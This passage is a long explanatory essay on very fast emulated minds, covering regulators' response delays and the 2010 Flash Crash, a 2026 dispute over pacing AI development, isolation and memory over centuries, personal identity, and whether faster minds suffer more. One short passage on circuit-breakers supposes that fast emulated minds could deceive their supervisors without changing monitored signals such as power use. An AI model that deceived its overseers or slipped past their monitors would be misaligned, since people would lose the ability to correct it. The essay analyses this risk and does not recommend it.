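The controllers can bring the error down to zero only if r × τ, the error's growth rate times their delay in responding, is less than 1. Otherwise no correction strength g works, because weak corrections let the error grow and strong ones overshoot. Suppose risky lending grows by 1 per cent a day and regulators respond 30 days late. Then r × τ is 0.3, so they can control it. If only the lending speeds up, by a factor of k, they lose control once k passes about 3.3. At k = 1,000, they would have to respond within 2.4 hours. If the regulators speed up by the same factor, r × τ stays at 0.3 and they keep control.

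Empires had this problem when news travelled by horse. Sandberg notes that an empire can't hold together if a rebellious province can dig in and raise an army before troops from the capital arrive. Empires usually responded by appointing local governors who could act alone. Fast minds in a data centre would be like a distant province even if the building were near parliament, because at k = 1,000 they would experience nineteen years between weekly cabinet meetings. A government might appoint fast officials to supervise them on the spot, but it would have to trust those officials as emperors had to trust governors, and governors sometimes led rebellions themselves.

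Automatic controllers can close a cybernetic gap by reacting fast enough to control a process, without necessarily narrowing the ethical gap, because the people responsible still need time to think about the goal. For example, a program might set the price of bottled water every millisecond so that no shop ever runs out. In a flood, it might raise the price twentyfold before anyone had asked whether it should.

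Sandberg's examples come from war. As drones become faster, the human pilot becomes the main bottleneck, yet a responsible decision to fire takes time, and the pilot gets blamed both for being slow and for being wrong. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, barely enough for a telephone call between leaders. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes about five minutes, so the leaders would have almost no time to find out that a launch was an accident.

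Many human systems have layers that change at different speeds. A constitution changes slowest, followed by laws, policies, social norms and finally fashions. Each layer can steer the next because it is not much slower. Sandberg warns that if the link between layers breaks, nobody has meaningful control. He thinks this may have contributed to the financial crisis, when regulators did not understand the new products that banks were trading.

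Governments could speed up some of their own work. Software can already check a form or apply a clear rule in milliseconds. Sandberg expects this to suit routine decisions, but he sees two dangers. People might be subject to decisions they can't understand and never agreed to. Officials might also come to prefer automatic procedures, because they are quick and cheap, over slower ones that require judgement, and so stop governing matters that can't be reduced to clear rules.

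### Slow, medium and fast transitions

How much people can do also depends on how quickly fast or highly capable minds arrive. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, medium if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. Sandberg explains that the speed matters because it determines what people have time to do. In a slow transition, society can debate, try out policies and correct them. In a medium one, there may be no time for careful thought, but people can still carry out plans they made beforehand. A fast one is over before any human decision can affect it.

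The same event can therefore be slow for one institution and fast for another. During a two-year transition, a company could rewrite its safety rules several times, but many legislatures would still be drafting their first bill. On the earlier estimate, in which minds design their own processors but wait three months for each batch, k rises from 1 to about 1,000 in six and a half years, which is long enough for one or two elections. k then passes 1,000,000 in the following two and a half years, and there might be no election in that time.

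### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of people losing track of a process that ran much faster than they did. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

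At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went through. The sale took about 20 minutes, though the same investor had once spent more than five hours selling that many contracts.

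The program adjusted its selling speed to the volume of trading, which turned out to be a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon started selling them on, largely to one another. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell by about 3 per cent. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

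At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds because the next trades could have pushed the price too far in one jump. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to read and understand a screen, but a program that reacts in a millisecond could have reacted 5,000 times. The exchange had decided in advance what to do, which is the kind of action that remains possible in a medium transition.

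Shares did worse, partly because many trading firms had built their own pauses into their software so that people could check what was going on when prices moved too far. These pauses worked as planned, but they took many buyers out of the market at the same moment. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. By 3:00 most prices had returned to sensible levels, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

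The Chicago exchange disputed the regulators' explanation, objecting that the investor's orders made up less than 9 per cent of E-Mini trading while the program ran. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to placing orders that he meant to cancel, which US prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. People disagree about what started the fall, but nobody seriously disputes how fast it happened. The regulators needed almost five months to explain about twenty minutes of trading, roughly ten thousand times as long as the trading itself.

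### Why a halt catches only what it measures

The US share markets already had a circuit-breaker, a rule that halts all trading after a large fall, but it wasn't triggered that afternoon. It required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index of thirty large companies, and the Dow was down about 9.2 per cent at its lowest point. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules did not require a halt for a fall of that size after 2:30. The designers had in mind falls that took a day rather than ten minutes, and they hadn't planned for hundreds of individual shares collapsing while the index fell less.

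Sandberg explains that a good circuit-breaker would need to monitor a quantity that crosses the limit whenever something is wrong, and only then. Otherwise it will miss real trouble or give false alarms. A badly chosen quantity may also fail to measure what the designers care about. He adds that people who rely on such a circuit-breaker may feel safer than they are.

Regulators responded to the Flash Crash with halts for individual shares, but these could stop trading too often. On the morning of 24 August 2015, a steep fall at the opening set off nearly 1,300 halts in more than 400 shares and funds. Many traders complained that the halts made the confusion worse, because they couldn't work out what a fund was worth when trading in it kept stopping.

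Prices also can't show whether traders have their facts right. Sandberg recounts that the oil price jumped in October 2013 after the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur War, fought forty years earlier. Some traders or their programs mistook it for current news. Checking would have been too slow, and once the price was moving, even someone who knew the truth could lose money by acting on it. A trading halt would have helped only if the price had moved far enough to trigger one, and a false rumour might not move it that far.

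An automatic halt for a building full of fast minds would face the same problem, and it would be harder to solve. Its designers could measure the building's power use or the number of messages leaving it, but a thousand emulated people might deceive their supervisors without changing either figure. At k = 1,000, they would have six weeks to plan for every hour their supervisors spent in a meeting.

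A speed limit needs no such measurement. Some stock exchanges delay every order by a fraction of a millisecond to reduce the advantage of being slightly faster than everyone else. Sandberg cites these delays as an example of how governments can regulate speed itself. With a limit of k = 10, a consultation would last ten months for a fast mind instead of 82 years. But the limit would also remove most of what made the minds useful, and anyone who secretly ignored it would have a large advantage.

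### The 2026 argument over pacing AI

A related dispute broke out in 2026 over how fast companies should improve their AI systems. It concerns the pace of development rather than thinking speed (k), since a model can improve quickly from month to month and still think slowly. Earlier that year, in June, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In the several years that Congress can take to act, he writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses. In medicine, he worries instead that slow regulators would hold up useful drugs. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process, and he thinks a surge of good candidates would overwhelm it.

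Amodei's better-known essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), uses the argument only in passing. He calls for companies to slow down mainly because AI's capabilities are growing faster than the work on making it safe, and mentions more time for public debate as a further benefit. He later says that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should agree on standards in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, though he still considers a complete pause neither possible nor desirable.

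Several people immediately rejected the calls for an AI slowdown. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, questioned the companies' motives and asked why they needed the government's help to slow down when nothing was stopping them from doing it themselves (Huang and Isaac, *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*). Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

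Sacks has a point about motives, since a rule that slows everyone can protect the companies already in front. But Trump's remark suggests an answer to Sacks's question, which is that a company that slows down alone falls behind, like the architect who stops to talk to her client while her rival keeps drawing. In Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), the investor Gene Munster calls this a prisoner's dilemma and therefore doubts that the companies will slow down meaningfully. Amodei's plan depends on the companies slowing down together, with outside evaluators in each one to check. The parts that need governments would have to go through the same slow institutions he complains about.

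## What isolation and very long lives would do to a human mind

A uniform speed-up does not itself change a mind, but the mind still has to live through the extra time. An emulated woman running at 1,000 times human speed lives three centuries in about 110 days. If everyone she knows runs at ordinary speed, she spends most of those centuries alone.

### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell with almost no company. According to *Shrinking the footprint of the criminal legal system*, about 48,000 people were living this way in 2021, and a tenth of them had done so for three years. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience three years in about 26 hours of clock time.

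*Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, covering 382,440 prisoners, that compared people who had been in solitary with people who had not. Five of the studies, with 4,517 prisoners, measured psychological symptoms in ways that allowed their results to be combined. Prisoners who had been in solitary scored 0.45 standard deviations worse, so the average one had worse symptoms than about two-thirds of the others. In the largest study of deaths, which followed nearly 230,000 people, those who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely as the others to kill themselves within a year of release. In two studies, their risk of self-harm was 1.56 and 6.89 times that of other prisoners.

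These figures show serious harm, but not that most people in solitary go mad. They also come from comparisons rather than experiments. Prisons often isolate people who are already disturbed, and the better studies may not adjust enough for earlier mental illness. Two studies followed prisoners over time and got different results. In one, prisoners generally improved over two months in solitary. In the other, they stayed depressed for up to three months while prisoners outside solitary got better. Neither controlled for other differences between the groups.

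*Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* looked at prisoners who serve a fixed term in isolation as a punishment, and found no sign that the fixed term made isolation less harmful. A fast mind can work out exactly how long it must wait for Monday morning, but knowing this may not help it either.

A prison cell is also small, noisy and bare, and the prisoner controls little in it, whereas an emulated woman could have a house, a garden and a library. The prison studies can't separate the effects of isolation from those of the other conditions, so they are a good reason to worry about a lone fast mind but can't be used to calculate how badly it would fare. They also exclude people who chose to be alone.

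### Crews in Antarctica and on simulated Mars

If the woman has a few equally fast companions, isolated crews are a better comparison. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports on six healthy men who spent 520 days in a sealed facility in Moscow. The men filled in weekly questionnaires on mood, depression and conflict, and for most of the mission their messages to the outside arrived late, as they would on a flight to Mars.

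The six men reacted very differently. Two showed no disturbance or distress in 17 months. One reported symptoms of depression, usually slight, in 93 per cent of weeks. Another developed lasting insomnia and was often less alert as a result. Two of the men accounted for 85 per cent of the conflicts that the crew reported. The group's average depression score roughly doubled between the first and second halves of the period, but only from about 1.5 to 3 on a scale that runs to 100.

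A more recent crew of four left a simulated Mars base in Houston on 31 October 2026, after 378 days in which messages took up to 22 minutes each way. In NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026), the medical officer, Ellen Ellis, says that on most days she didn't feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026) reports that one member received more than 4,000 emails, or nearly eleven a day, although the crew once went two weeks without any outside contact. For the woman to get eleven emails per subjective day at k = 1,000, her friends living at ordinary speed would have to send her almost 11,000 a day.

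People isolated in a group don't always fare well. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* describes a crew who wore sensors that recorded who spent time near whom during ten months of an Antarctic winter. They lived close together throughout but split into subgroups and grew more suspicious. *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms* cites a finding that 5.2 per cent of people on long Antarctic stays developed a psychiatric disorder.

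Isolation may also change the brain physically. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* describes a 14-month stay at Neumayer III, a German Antarctic station, during which the crew's dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories, shrank by about 7 per cent. At Concordia, another station, crew members lost grey matter in several regions and had partly recovered it five months after they left. Thin air might explain some of the loss at Concordia, which is at over 3,200 metres, but Neumayer III is near sea level. A comfortable virtual world would prevent shrinkage caused by cold or darkness, but an accurate emulation should still suffer something equivalent if the cause was too little variety.

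*Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* lists the main strains of a winter there, including monotonous surroundings, confinement, little privacy and seeing the same few people. A virtual world could remove most of these with little extra computing power, but real companions would need their own. If each mind used a brain's 15 to 20 watts multiplied by the speed-up, k, a crew of four would need 60 to 80 kilowatts at k = 1,000 and 60 to 80 megawatts at k = 1,000,000.

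Space agencies and polar programmes picked these crews from healthy volunteers, who knew when they could go home. Random people would probably do worse. But anyone staffing a fast community could be even choosier, by copying someone like the two untroubled men in Moscow. Hanson expects such selection to make ems grittier and less neurotic than people today. Even so, the longest of these missions would take only twelve and a half hours of outside time at k = 1,000, so none of them can show how a crew would feel after a full week of outside time.

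### Madness or contented work

Readers who discussed Cannell's essay on fast minds disagreed about how isolation and very long lives would affect a human mind. Cannell imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human, which lived on text and wrote a book every thirty seconds. One reader was confident only that he himself would go mad in that position. He pointed out that very few hermits have gone ten years without human contact, and this mind would experience ten years in less than six minutes of real time.

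Cannell accepted that many people would go mad, but not that everyone would. He pointed out that writers shut themselves away to work and that some monks seek solitude. He added that the mind could exchange emails, or slow down when it wanted to talk. The critic replied that a writer who disappears for a few years already counts as a strange recluse, and that this mind would live through those years in a minute or two of outside time. Someone else suggested that a fast programmer could happily spend months perfecting a piece of software without waiting for anyone. The critic asked how many programmers would want to do that in solitary confinement, and another reader concluded from the question that the critic couldn't be a programmer.

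The disagreement is partly about temperament, and the experience of the six men in Moscow suggests that each side is right about some people. It also comes partly from assuming that the mind must sit through the wait for an answer. An emulation can pause until the answer arrives and experience no wait, so it has to be alone only if it chooses to keep working.

Slowing down for company would reduce the mind's average speed more than Cannell's reply suggests, because Amdahl's law applies to conversation too. Suppose the mind wants an hour of ordinary company in every subjective day. That hour takes an hour of real time, and the other 23 take less than a tenth of a second at k = 1,000,000, so the mind averages only 24 times human speed. With an hour of company a week, it averages 168 times. To average 8,700 times, it could have only one hour of company per subjective year, which few people would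 find enough.

Cannell's better answer was that anyone who can build one such mind can build two or three, who could keep each other company at full speed. The critic thought these minds would then care little about people too slow to talk to.

### Three hundred years of memories

Company doesn't solve the problems that come with age. The first is whether a human memory has room for three centuries.

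In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information an adult holds in long-term memory. His analysis of experiments suggested that people retain roughly two bits a second of what they read, see and hear. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that adds up to about three billion bits. People also forget, and Landauer's estimates were around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. At the same rate, 300 years would add up to about 13 billion bits if nothing were lost, which would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

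Landauer estimated how much people do remember, which may be far less than they could. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus and concluded that they come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for each to store 4.7 bits. If 10^14 human synapses each stored that much, they could hold 470,000 times Landauer's billion bits and would take eleven million years to fill at two bits per waking second. Real brains can't use their synapses so efficiently, because each memory is spread over many synapses, which also have other functions. The true limit could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

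A full brain can keep learning, but new learning changes synapses that already help to store older memories, so the old ones fade or blur. A woman of 300 would still be able to learn her new neighbour's name, but she might have forgotten her mother's.

She could keep a diary, and Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a complete copy of themselves every five subjective minutes. But she could read that she once had a red bicycle and still not remember it. Engineers could give her more synapses, but that would change more than her speed.

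### Hanson on old minds

Hanson expects the main trouble with old ems to be rigidity. He argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become less flexible as they gain experience. Large programs age in a similar way, because each change has to fit all the earlier ones, until writing a new program is easier than changing the old one again. He therefore expects ems to lose out to younger competitors and retire within a few subjective centuries. At k = 1,000, that could happen within a year of starting work.

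An emulation need not copy the damage that builds up in a living brain as it ages. But if learning itself makes a mind rigid, repairs won't help. The only cure would be to go back to an earlier saved copy and lose everything learned since.

The evidence for Hanson's timing is weak because nobody has lived much past 120. Old people tend to find new skills harder to learn, but their brains have also aged physically, so it is difficult to tell how much of the effect comes from experience. Hanson himself puts the most productive age for typical ems at 50 or more, so he doesn't think experience is a handicap early on. He is also describing a very competitive economy, in which an em can lose her job by being slightly worse than a younger copy. A 250-year-old who can't keep up with new methods and prefers her old friends and familiar surroundings is still recognisably human.

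### Williams on the tedium of immortality

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a very long life would go wrong even if the mind kept all its abilities. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he discussed Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, who took an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies. An emulation at k = 1,000 that started at age 42 on 1 January would reach her age of 342 in the third week of April.

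Williams's argument depends on categorical desires, his term for desires that give a person a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up is one. Wanting a comfortable bed usually isn't, because people want one only on the assumption that they will be alive to sleep in it. Williams then set two conditions for an endless life to be worth wanting. The person living it must be the same person who wants it now, and their future aims must be related closely enough to their present ones.

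He argued that no endless life can meet both conditions and stay interesting. If Elina's character stays the same, eventually everything that could mean something to a woman of that character will have happened to her, and she will be bored. If her character changes enough for new things to interest her, the later life may be good, but it is unclear why the Elina of today should look forward to it.

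In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), a well-known reply, John Martin Fischer distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from those that can be repeated. A person who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may have no wish to climb it again, but good food, sex, music and prayer can keep giving pleasure if they don't come too often. He argues that a life with a varied supply of these could remain worth living. Fischer also points out that people already accept large changes of character in an ordinary lifetime, as long as the changes are gradual and happen for reasons they can understand. Few twenty-year-olds, for example, would refuse to live to seventy just because their interests will have changed by then.

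Fischer seems right that three centuries need not be boring, at least for people who still enjoy pleasures such as good meals. Williams was writing about endless life, in which anyone with even a tiny continuing chance of becoming permanently bored would eventually become so. But a mind that can pause or stop doesn't have to live for ever, and neither did Elina, who could choose to die. Williams also considered someone happily absorbed in intellectual work for all eternity, much like Cannell's contented writer. He objected that a person completely absorbed in her work has, in a sense, lost the self that was supposed to survive.

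Forgetting makes boredom less likely. A woman who has forgotten a novel, a city or a proof can enjoy it again after a century. But forgetting also gradually weakens her connection to the woman who first enjoyed it, which raises Williams's other worry again.

All this would apply to anyone who lived for three hundred years. Speed makes boredom more likely only if the mind depends on the slow world for new things. Publishers bring out roughly two million books a year, which is 2,000 per subjective year at k = 1,000, still more than anyone can read, but only two at k = 1,000,000. If a novelist takes three years over each book, a reader at k = 1,000 would wait three thousand subjective years for the next one.

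### Lewis's Methuselah

In *Survival and Identity* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis imagined that the biblical Methuselah, who lived to 969, gradually lost old memories as new ones crowded them out. Methuselah remembers hardly anything from more than 130 years earlier. At 150, he has few memories from before he was 20, and when he dies, he has few from before he was 839. His opinions and character change at the same rate, so little of what they were at 90 remains at 220.

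Lewis treated a person as a series of short stages joined by the right mental links, such as memories and lasting traits. For simplicity, he supposed that two of Methuselah's stages are linked if and only if they are no more than 137 years apart. On this assumption, the Methuselah of 100 and the Methuselah of 300 are different people.

| In Methuselah's life | Subjective time | Objective time at k = 1,000 |
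|---|---|---|
| Memories and character almost vanish | 130 years | 47 days |
| Longest span of one person | 137 years | 50 days |
| Whole life | 969 years | 354 days |

Methuselah's 969 years hold seven 137-year spans, with ten years left over, but nothing marks where one person stops and another begins. The stage at 400 belongs to a person who lasts from 263 to 400, to another who lasts from 400 to 537, and to infinitely many in between. This is less absurd than it sounds, because Lewis had a way of counting under which people who share their present stage count as one, so there is only one Methuselah at any given moment.

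Many philosophers would say that there is only one Methuselah throughout. The man of 900 remembers being 800, the man of 800 remembered being 700, and so on back to infancy. On this view, an unbroken chain of such links is enough for someone to remain the same person, even if nothing directly links the old man to the infant. These philosophers disagree with Lewis about whether identity needs direct links. The question applies to lives of any length, but people rarely have to answer it when lives are short.

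Lewis made up the numbers in his thought experiment. If "hardly any" memories means 5 per cent after 137 years, and memories fade at a constant rate, Methuselah loses half of them about every thirty years. Real memories don't fade so evenly. In the 1980s the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested more than 700 people who had learned Spanish at school up to fifty years earlier. They had forgotten a good deal in the first three to six years, but what remained hardly changed for decades. Some links might therefore last much longer than 137 years, especially those a person keeps using, such as her name for her sister or her way of telling a joke.

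### Sandberg's change budget

Sandberg discusses identity in terms of how much a system changes rather than how much time passes. Any complex system that learns from its surroundings also changes itself. He suggests that such a system has a "change budget", the amount it can change while remaining the same in the ways that matter. Which ways matter depends on the system and on who is asking. He applies the idea to software and organisations as well as people. A mind that processes information faster also changes faster, so it uses up its budget sooner.

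This fits Lewis's Methuselah well, since 137 years of ordinary change use up the budget whether they happen over 137 years or 50 days. But Sandberg also says that a transformation that would destroy an identity if it happened at once may preserve it if it happens gradually, so the total amount of change can't be all that matters. A budget that refills over time would fit this better, and it is closer to the view that a chain of small steps is enough to preserve identity.

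A change that feels gradual to the person changing can also seem sudden to someone else. Suppose the woman's husband stays at ordinary speed and goes away for two and a half weeks. At k = 1,000, about fifty years pass for her. Each of her changes followed from the last, and she may feel that she has simply grown older. He comes home to someone who has changed as much as most people do between 30 and 80, and who may need her notes to recall the name of their honeymoon hotel. Sandberg says that people with a stake in something find gradual change easier to accept, but for the husband this change wasn't gradual. Such a long life would have changed her at any speed, but she lived it so fast that he had no chance to change with her.

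### How far a fast community would drift

The same thing could happen between a fast community and everyone else. Cannell argued that groups grow apart when new ideas arise within them faster than messages can travel between them. Among hunter-gatherers, news took months to cross a continent, or more than a billion neural steps of one millisecond each, and their languages and customs split repeatedly. A message now crosses the world in about a quarter of a second, or 250 steps. For minds running a million times faster (k = 1,000,000), the same delay would last 250 million steps, which Cannell compared to communication in the Roman Empire.

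The comparison is somewhat too gloomy. A quarter-second delay at k = 1,000,000 lasts just under three subjective days, while the Pony Express took about ten days to carry a letter from Missouri to California. At k = 1,000 it lasts about four subjective minutes, so two equally fast communities could easily keep in touch.

People running at ordinary speed are much harder to keep in touch with, because they need time to think of something to say. In one ordinary year, the members of a community at k = 1,000 talk among themselves for a thousand subjective years but receive only one year's worth of news from outside.

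Few English speakers today can read the thousand-year-old *Beowulf* manuscript without lessons. The language of fast minds would probably change more slowly than English has. Much language change comes from children, who learn the language a little differently from their parents, and Hanson expects em children to be rare. Long-lived people with recordings of their own youth might also keep their old habits of speech. They could keep ordinary English for writing to people who run at normal speed, as European scholars kept Latin.

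Knowledge would drift further. If ten fast mathematicians each wrote a book every five subjective years, they would publish 2,000 books in an ordinary year, and a slow mathematician might manage to study ten. The fast mathematicians' work might not always be worth following, though. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Branwen thinks a real group that shut itself away for a thousand years, as scholars do in Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem*, would almost certainly waste its time, like the researchers in his chamber, whom nobody outside can correct.

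Values are the hardest to predict. The crew in Moscow reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another. The slow messages may not have caused these conflicts, since mission control also gave the orders, but the result suggests that a small group can easily come to see outsiders as the problem. Hanson expects ems to reject many values that people hold dear today, mostly because of poverty and competition, which would affect ems similarly at k = 1.

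A person who lived for three centuries at ordinary speed would outlive her friends, but she could learn new words and customs along with everyone else. At k = 1,000, she would live those three centuries in about 110 days. Her friends would still be there, hardly changed, and she would have become foreign to them. If her community had saved copies of its members from the day it sped up, it could wake hers to talk to them. The copy would get on well with her friends but might need an interpreter to talk to the woman who had lived through the three centuries.

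## Whether a faster mind's experience counts for more

Suppose a woman running at k = 1,000 and a man living at ordinary speed get equally intense toothaches that last one minute by an ordinary clock. For the woman, that minute is 16.7 hours of subjective time. If she is conscious at all, she may have suffered a thousand times as much as the man, or no more than he did, depending on whether subjective time or clock time matters.

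### Bostrom and Yudkowsky's rule

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They measure subjective duration by the amount of processing, not by how long the experience seems to the person. A stimulant may make an hour seem longer, but they doubt that it changes the speed of the brain's basic computations much.

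One of their examples is an emulation sentenced to four years in prison. At k = 1,000, four calendar years are 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years take 35 hours. The rule seems to favour the 35 hours, but the right measure depends on the purpose of the sentence. If the judge wants to punish the woman or give her time to reform, the sentence should be measured in her subjective time. If the judge wants to protect the people she robbed, the right measure depends on how fast they live. A 35-hour sentence gives victims who run at her speed four subjective years of safety, but it gives ordinary victims only a day and a half. The rule doesn't apply to the victims' safety, because that doesn't depend on how long her experience lasts.

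Their other example is whether to relieve a fast mind's pain before a human's. Suppose a man and a woman whose mind runs 1,000 times faster than his both have toothaches, and a technician needs one minute to cure each. If he treats the man first, the man suffers for one minute and the woman for 2,000 subjective minutes, 2,001 in total. If he treats the woman first, the total is 1,002. By the ordinary clock, the total is three minutes in either order.

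In practice he could pause the woman while he treats the man, then run her at k = 1 during her own treatment. She would suffer for one subjective minute.

### Judged duration and felt duration

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues against a closely related rule. He claims that if two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, the one that feels longer is not worse for that reason alone.

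Judged duration, as he calls it, is only a belief about how much time has passed. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five has still had six minutes of pain. Felt duration is supposed to be part of the experience itself, which makes it much harder to study.

People's reports of how quickly time passes are weak evidence about it. Someone who says that an evening flew by may simply have looked at a clock and been surprised. In experiments with tones of up to half a minute, people's sense of how quickly time was passing was unrelated to their estimates of how long the tones lasted. Such reports also compare a moment with what is normal for the speaker, so an emulation who always runs at k = 1,000 would presumably say that time passes at its usual rate, as an ordinary person would.

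Mogensen therefore looks for what changes in a person's mind when time feels slow, and asks whether its normal value differs in other minds. He considers two theories.

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips hold that time seems to slow down in an emergency because people's thoughts speed up compared with the events around them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds the theory attractive but thinks that if it is right, felt duration doesn't matter in itself. If two people have the same pain for ten seconds and one of them thinks faster about his mortgage during it, his pain is no worse than the other's. Racing thoughts can make a pain worse by adding dread, but then they also make it more intense.

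This argument is less convincing for an emulation, because the pain speeds up along with the thoughts. If the tooth throbs once per subjective second, the man feels 60 throbs in the minute and the woman feels 60,000.

The other theory develops von Baer's idea that people measure time by counting sense impressions. In the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme's version, experience comes in separate frames, each of which feels like one unit of time. One piece of evidence for frames is that people who watch a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, like a wagon wheel in a film. This suggests that vision samples the world at intervals.

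If experience comes in discrete frames, a faster mind has more frames of pain in each minute, which might suggest that it suffers more. Mogensen objects that a mind could apparently have continuous experience, with no frames at all. If we counted such a mind's experience as one long frame for as long as it stayed conscious, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. The number of frames therefore can't be the basic measure of suffering, and anyone who thinks it matters has to explain why.

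Mogensen tries two explanations. The first is that more frames might let a person feel brief peaks of pain that slower perception would average out. Suppose a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. Someone who feels every change suffers an average badness of 34, while someone who feels only the average intensity, a constant 5, suffers 25. But having more frames doesn't make a steady ache any worse.

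Alternatively, each frame might be a flash of experience lasting x milliseconds, followed by y milliseconds of unconsciousness that nobody notices. Packing the flashes closer together would fill more of each minute with pain, but it could increase the total by a factor of at most

1 + y/x

If each flash of consciousness lasted 30 milliseconds and each gap 20, a pain could become at most 1.67 times worse. For it to become a thousand times worse, people would have to be conscious for only a thousandth of their ordinary waking lives. Mogensen adds that on this account the pain is worse because it fills more clock time, so objective duration is what matters after all. In a uniform speed-up, the flashes and gaps would shrink by the same proportion, so the woman would spend the same share of each minute in pain as the man.

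Mogensen concludes that we should doubt whether a digital mind running millions of times faster than a human would suffer millions of times more in the same minute. He doesn't claim to have ruled out every theory of felt duration, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to find a better one.

### Simone's simulated lives

Many people favour subjective time because of thought experiments about simulations. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Engineers then simulate her life several times at different speeds. One simulation takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but all contain the same experiences in the same order. It seems natural to think her pleasures and pains add up to the same amount each time. If they do, clock time can't be the right measure.

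Mogensen asks why the totals should be equal. One possible reason is that Simone couldn't tell the simulations apart. But whether she could depends on which moments we compare. Half an hour after both start, the fast Simone is middle-aged and the slow one is a newborn, so their experiences are easy to tell apart. We could compare them at the same age instead, but that assumes subjective time is the right measure.

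He also argues that one experience can be worse than another even if the mind having it can't tell the two apart. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a steady pain for one second and then stops existing, while another such mind feels the same pain for two seconds. Neither could tell which of the two it was, yet the two-second pain seems worse.

This is a good reply to the argument that Simone couldn't tell the difference, but it doesn't refute Bostrom and Yudkowsky's rule. If both minds run at the same speed, the two-second pain involves twice as much processing, so it is also twice as long under their rule. The rule and the clock give different durations only if the two-second pain is the one-second pain run at half speed. In that case, it is much less obvious that the two-second pain is worse.

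Another possible reason is that all the simulations carry out the same computation. In Brian Tomasik's discussion with other utilitarians, *Sentience and clock speed* (2011), Pablo Stafforini suggested that only the computation matters, and that running it faster fits the same experience into less time. Tomasik agreed, writing that if a computer needs twenty steps to produce some happiness, those steps matter equally however quickly it runs them.

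Mogensen replies that the standard mathematical model of computation leaves out time. This is a familiar objection to using it as a model of the mind, since experience happens in time. The model does seem incomplete, but it doesn't follow that a pain gets worse if the same steps take longer.

It makes more sense to count the seconds of brain activity that the computer simulates, which k measures, than to count the steps it takes. An emulation that updates its neurons every hundredth of a millisecond takes ten times as many steps as one that updates them every tenth of a millisecond, but it shouldn't feel ten times as much pain.

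Pauses are a problem for the view that an experience should be measured by clock time. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who asks what happens if we pause a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. Presumably the pause doesn't make a pain any worse, since nothing is happening. But a computer can also run a program slowly by pausing briefly after every step. If the long pause doesn't count, the short ones shouldn't either, and a pain slowed this way is no worse than the same pain at full speed. The argument doesn't cover a computer that is slow because all its parts are slow, but it would be strange if the badness of a pain depended on how the computer was slowed down.

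One participant in Tomasik's discussion thought relativity favoured subjective time, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about how long something lasts by the clock. Mogensen responds by using a clock that travels with the sufferer, since everyone can agree on what it shows. For the woman with toothache, this clock would sit beside her computer and show one minute.

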